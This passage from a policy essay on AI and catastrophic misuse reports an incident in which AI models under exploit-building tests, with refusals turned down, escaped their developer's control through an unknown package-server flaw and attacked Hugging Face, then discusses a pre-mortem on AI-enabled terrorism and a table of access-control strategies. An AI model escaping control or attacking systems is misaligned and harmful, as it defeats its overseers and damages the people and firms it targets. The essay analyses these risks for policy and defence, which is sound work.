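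Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the log to commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company.

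Hugging Face did not identify the attackers in its account. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, which were being tested on building exploits, with their refusals turned down. The models had escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a package server. A model can therefore escape its developer's control even when its weights are secret.

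Hugging Face needed a capable model that would read malicious code, and approved access to a commercial one might have been enough. The incident therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Clem Delangue, its chief executive, drew when he said it proved that AI safety needs broad access for defenders everywhere. OpenAI later added the company to its trusted access programme. But a victim can't wait for approval during an attack and may not want to send its passwords to another company, so Hugging Face advises defenders to set up a model on their own hardware beforehand. It also says the case is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

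The model it used, GLM-5.2, was several months behind the frontier. A rule that held back only the most dangerous weights could have left GLM-5.2 available, so defenders might get most of this benefit even if some weights were withheld. Many defenders would still gain little, because few hospitals or small firms have the chips and staff to run a model of that size in an emergency.

### A pre-mortem on the first major attack

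In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026 by Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could lead to a terrorist attack with cyber, biological or chemical weapons. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first such attack and outlines two hypothetical scenarios.

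Stephen Casper, interviewed in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), predicts that the attackers in a major event will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed frontier model with poor safeguards. He defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, thresholds that some AI laws already use.

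This prediction would be wrong if, for example, the attackers had stolen a model's weights or bypassed strong safeguards. But any closed model that had helped in an attack would look poorly safeguarded afterward, so the test is fair only if people agree beforehand on what counts as poor safeguards. Investigators would also have to identify the model, which is hard if the attackers ran it privately.

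A real inquiry would probably ask about some choices that distributors and governments have already made. Hugging Face removed one model advertised for offensive hacking and left similar ones online. The US government made its review of new models voluntary.

Other researchers expect less dramatic effects. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically, with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses, and that the result will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared threats are still hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. This is only partly reassuring, because open-weight models are becoming cheap and easy to adapt.

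*Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in combat and in its daily operations. Juelich also co-wrote the pre-mortem. Her report is evidence that terrorists will adopt the technology, but not that it lets them cause harm on the scale Casper describes.

The other strategies also need tests like the pre-mortem's predictions, because otherwise their supporters could explain away almost any outcome. The last column of the table lists some possible tests.

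| Strategy | Whom it affects | Cost to legitimate users | What would show that it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the most dangerous weights closed | Developers of the strongest open-weight models, download sites and hosts | Researchers and companies can't run the strongest models privately, or have to wait | Other developers publish equally dangerous weights within weeks |
| Control large pools of computing power | Large providers and their biggest customers | Identity checks and less privacy for large customers | Attackers run thousands of agents on small or scattered machines |
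| Give defenders a head start | Major labs, their chosen partners and software maintainers | Everyone else waits for the strongest models, and maintainers have more work | Attackers widely exploit flaws that defenders had found months earlier |
| Keep access wide | Anyone who can download a model | Few restrictions, but possibly more attacks to defend against | Investigators trace a major attack to an open-weight model and find that the attackers couldn't have managed without it |
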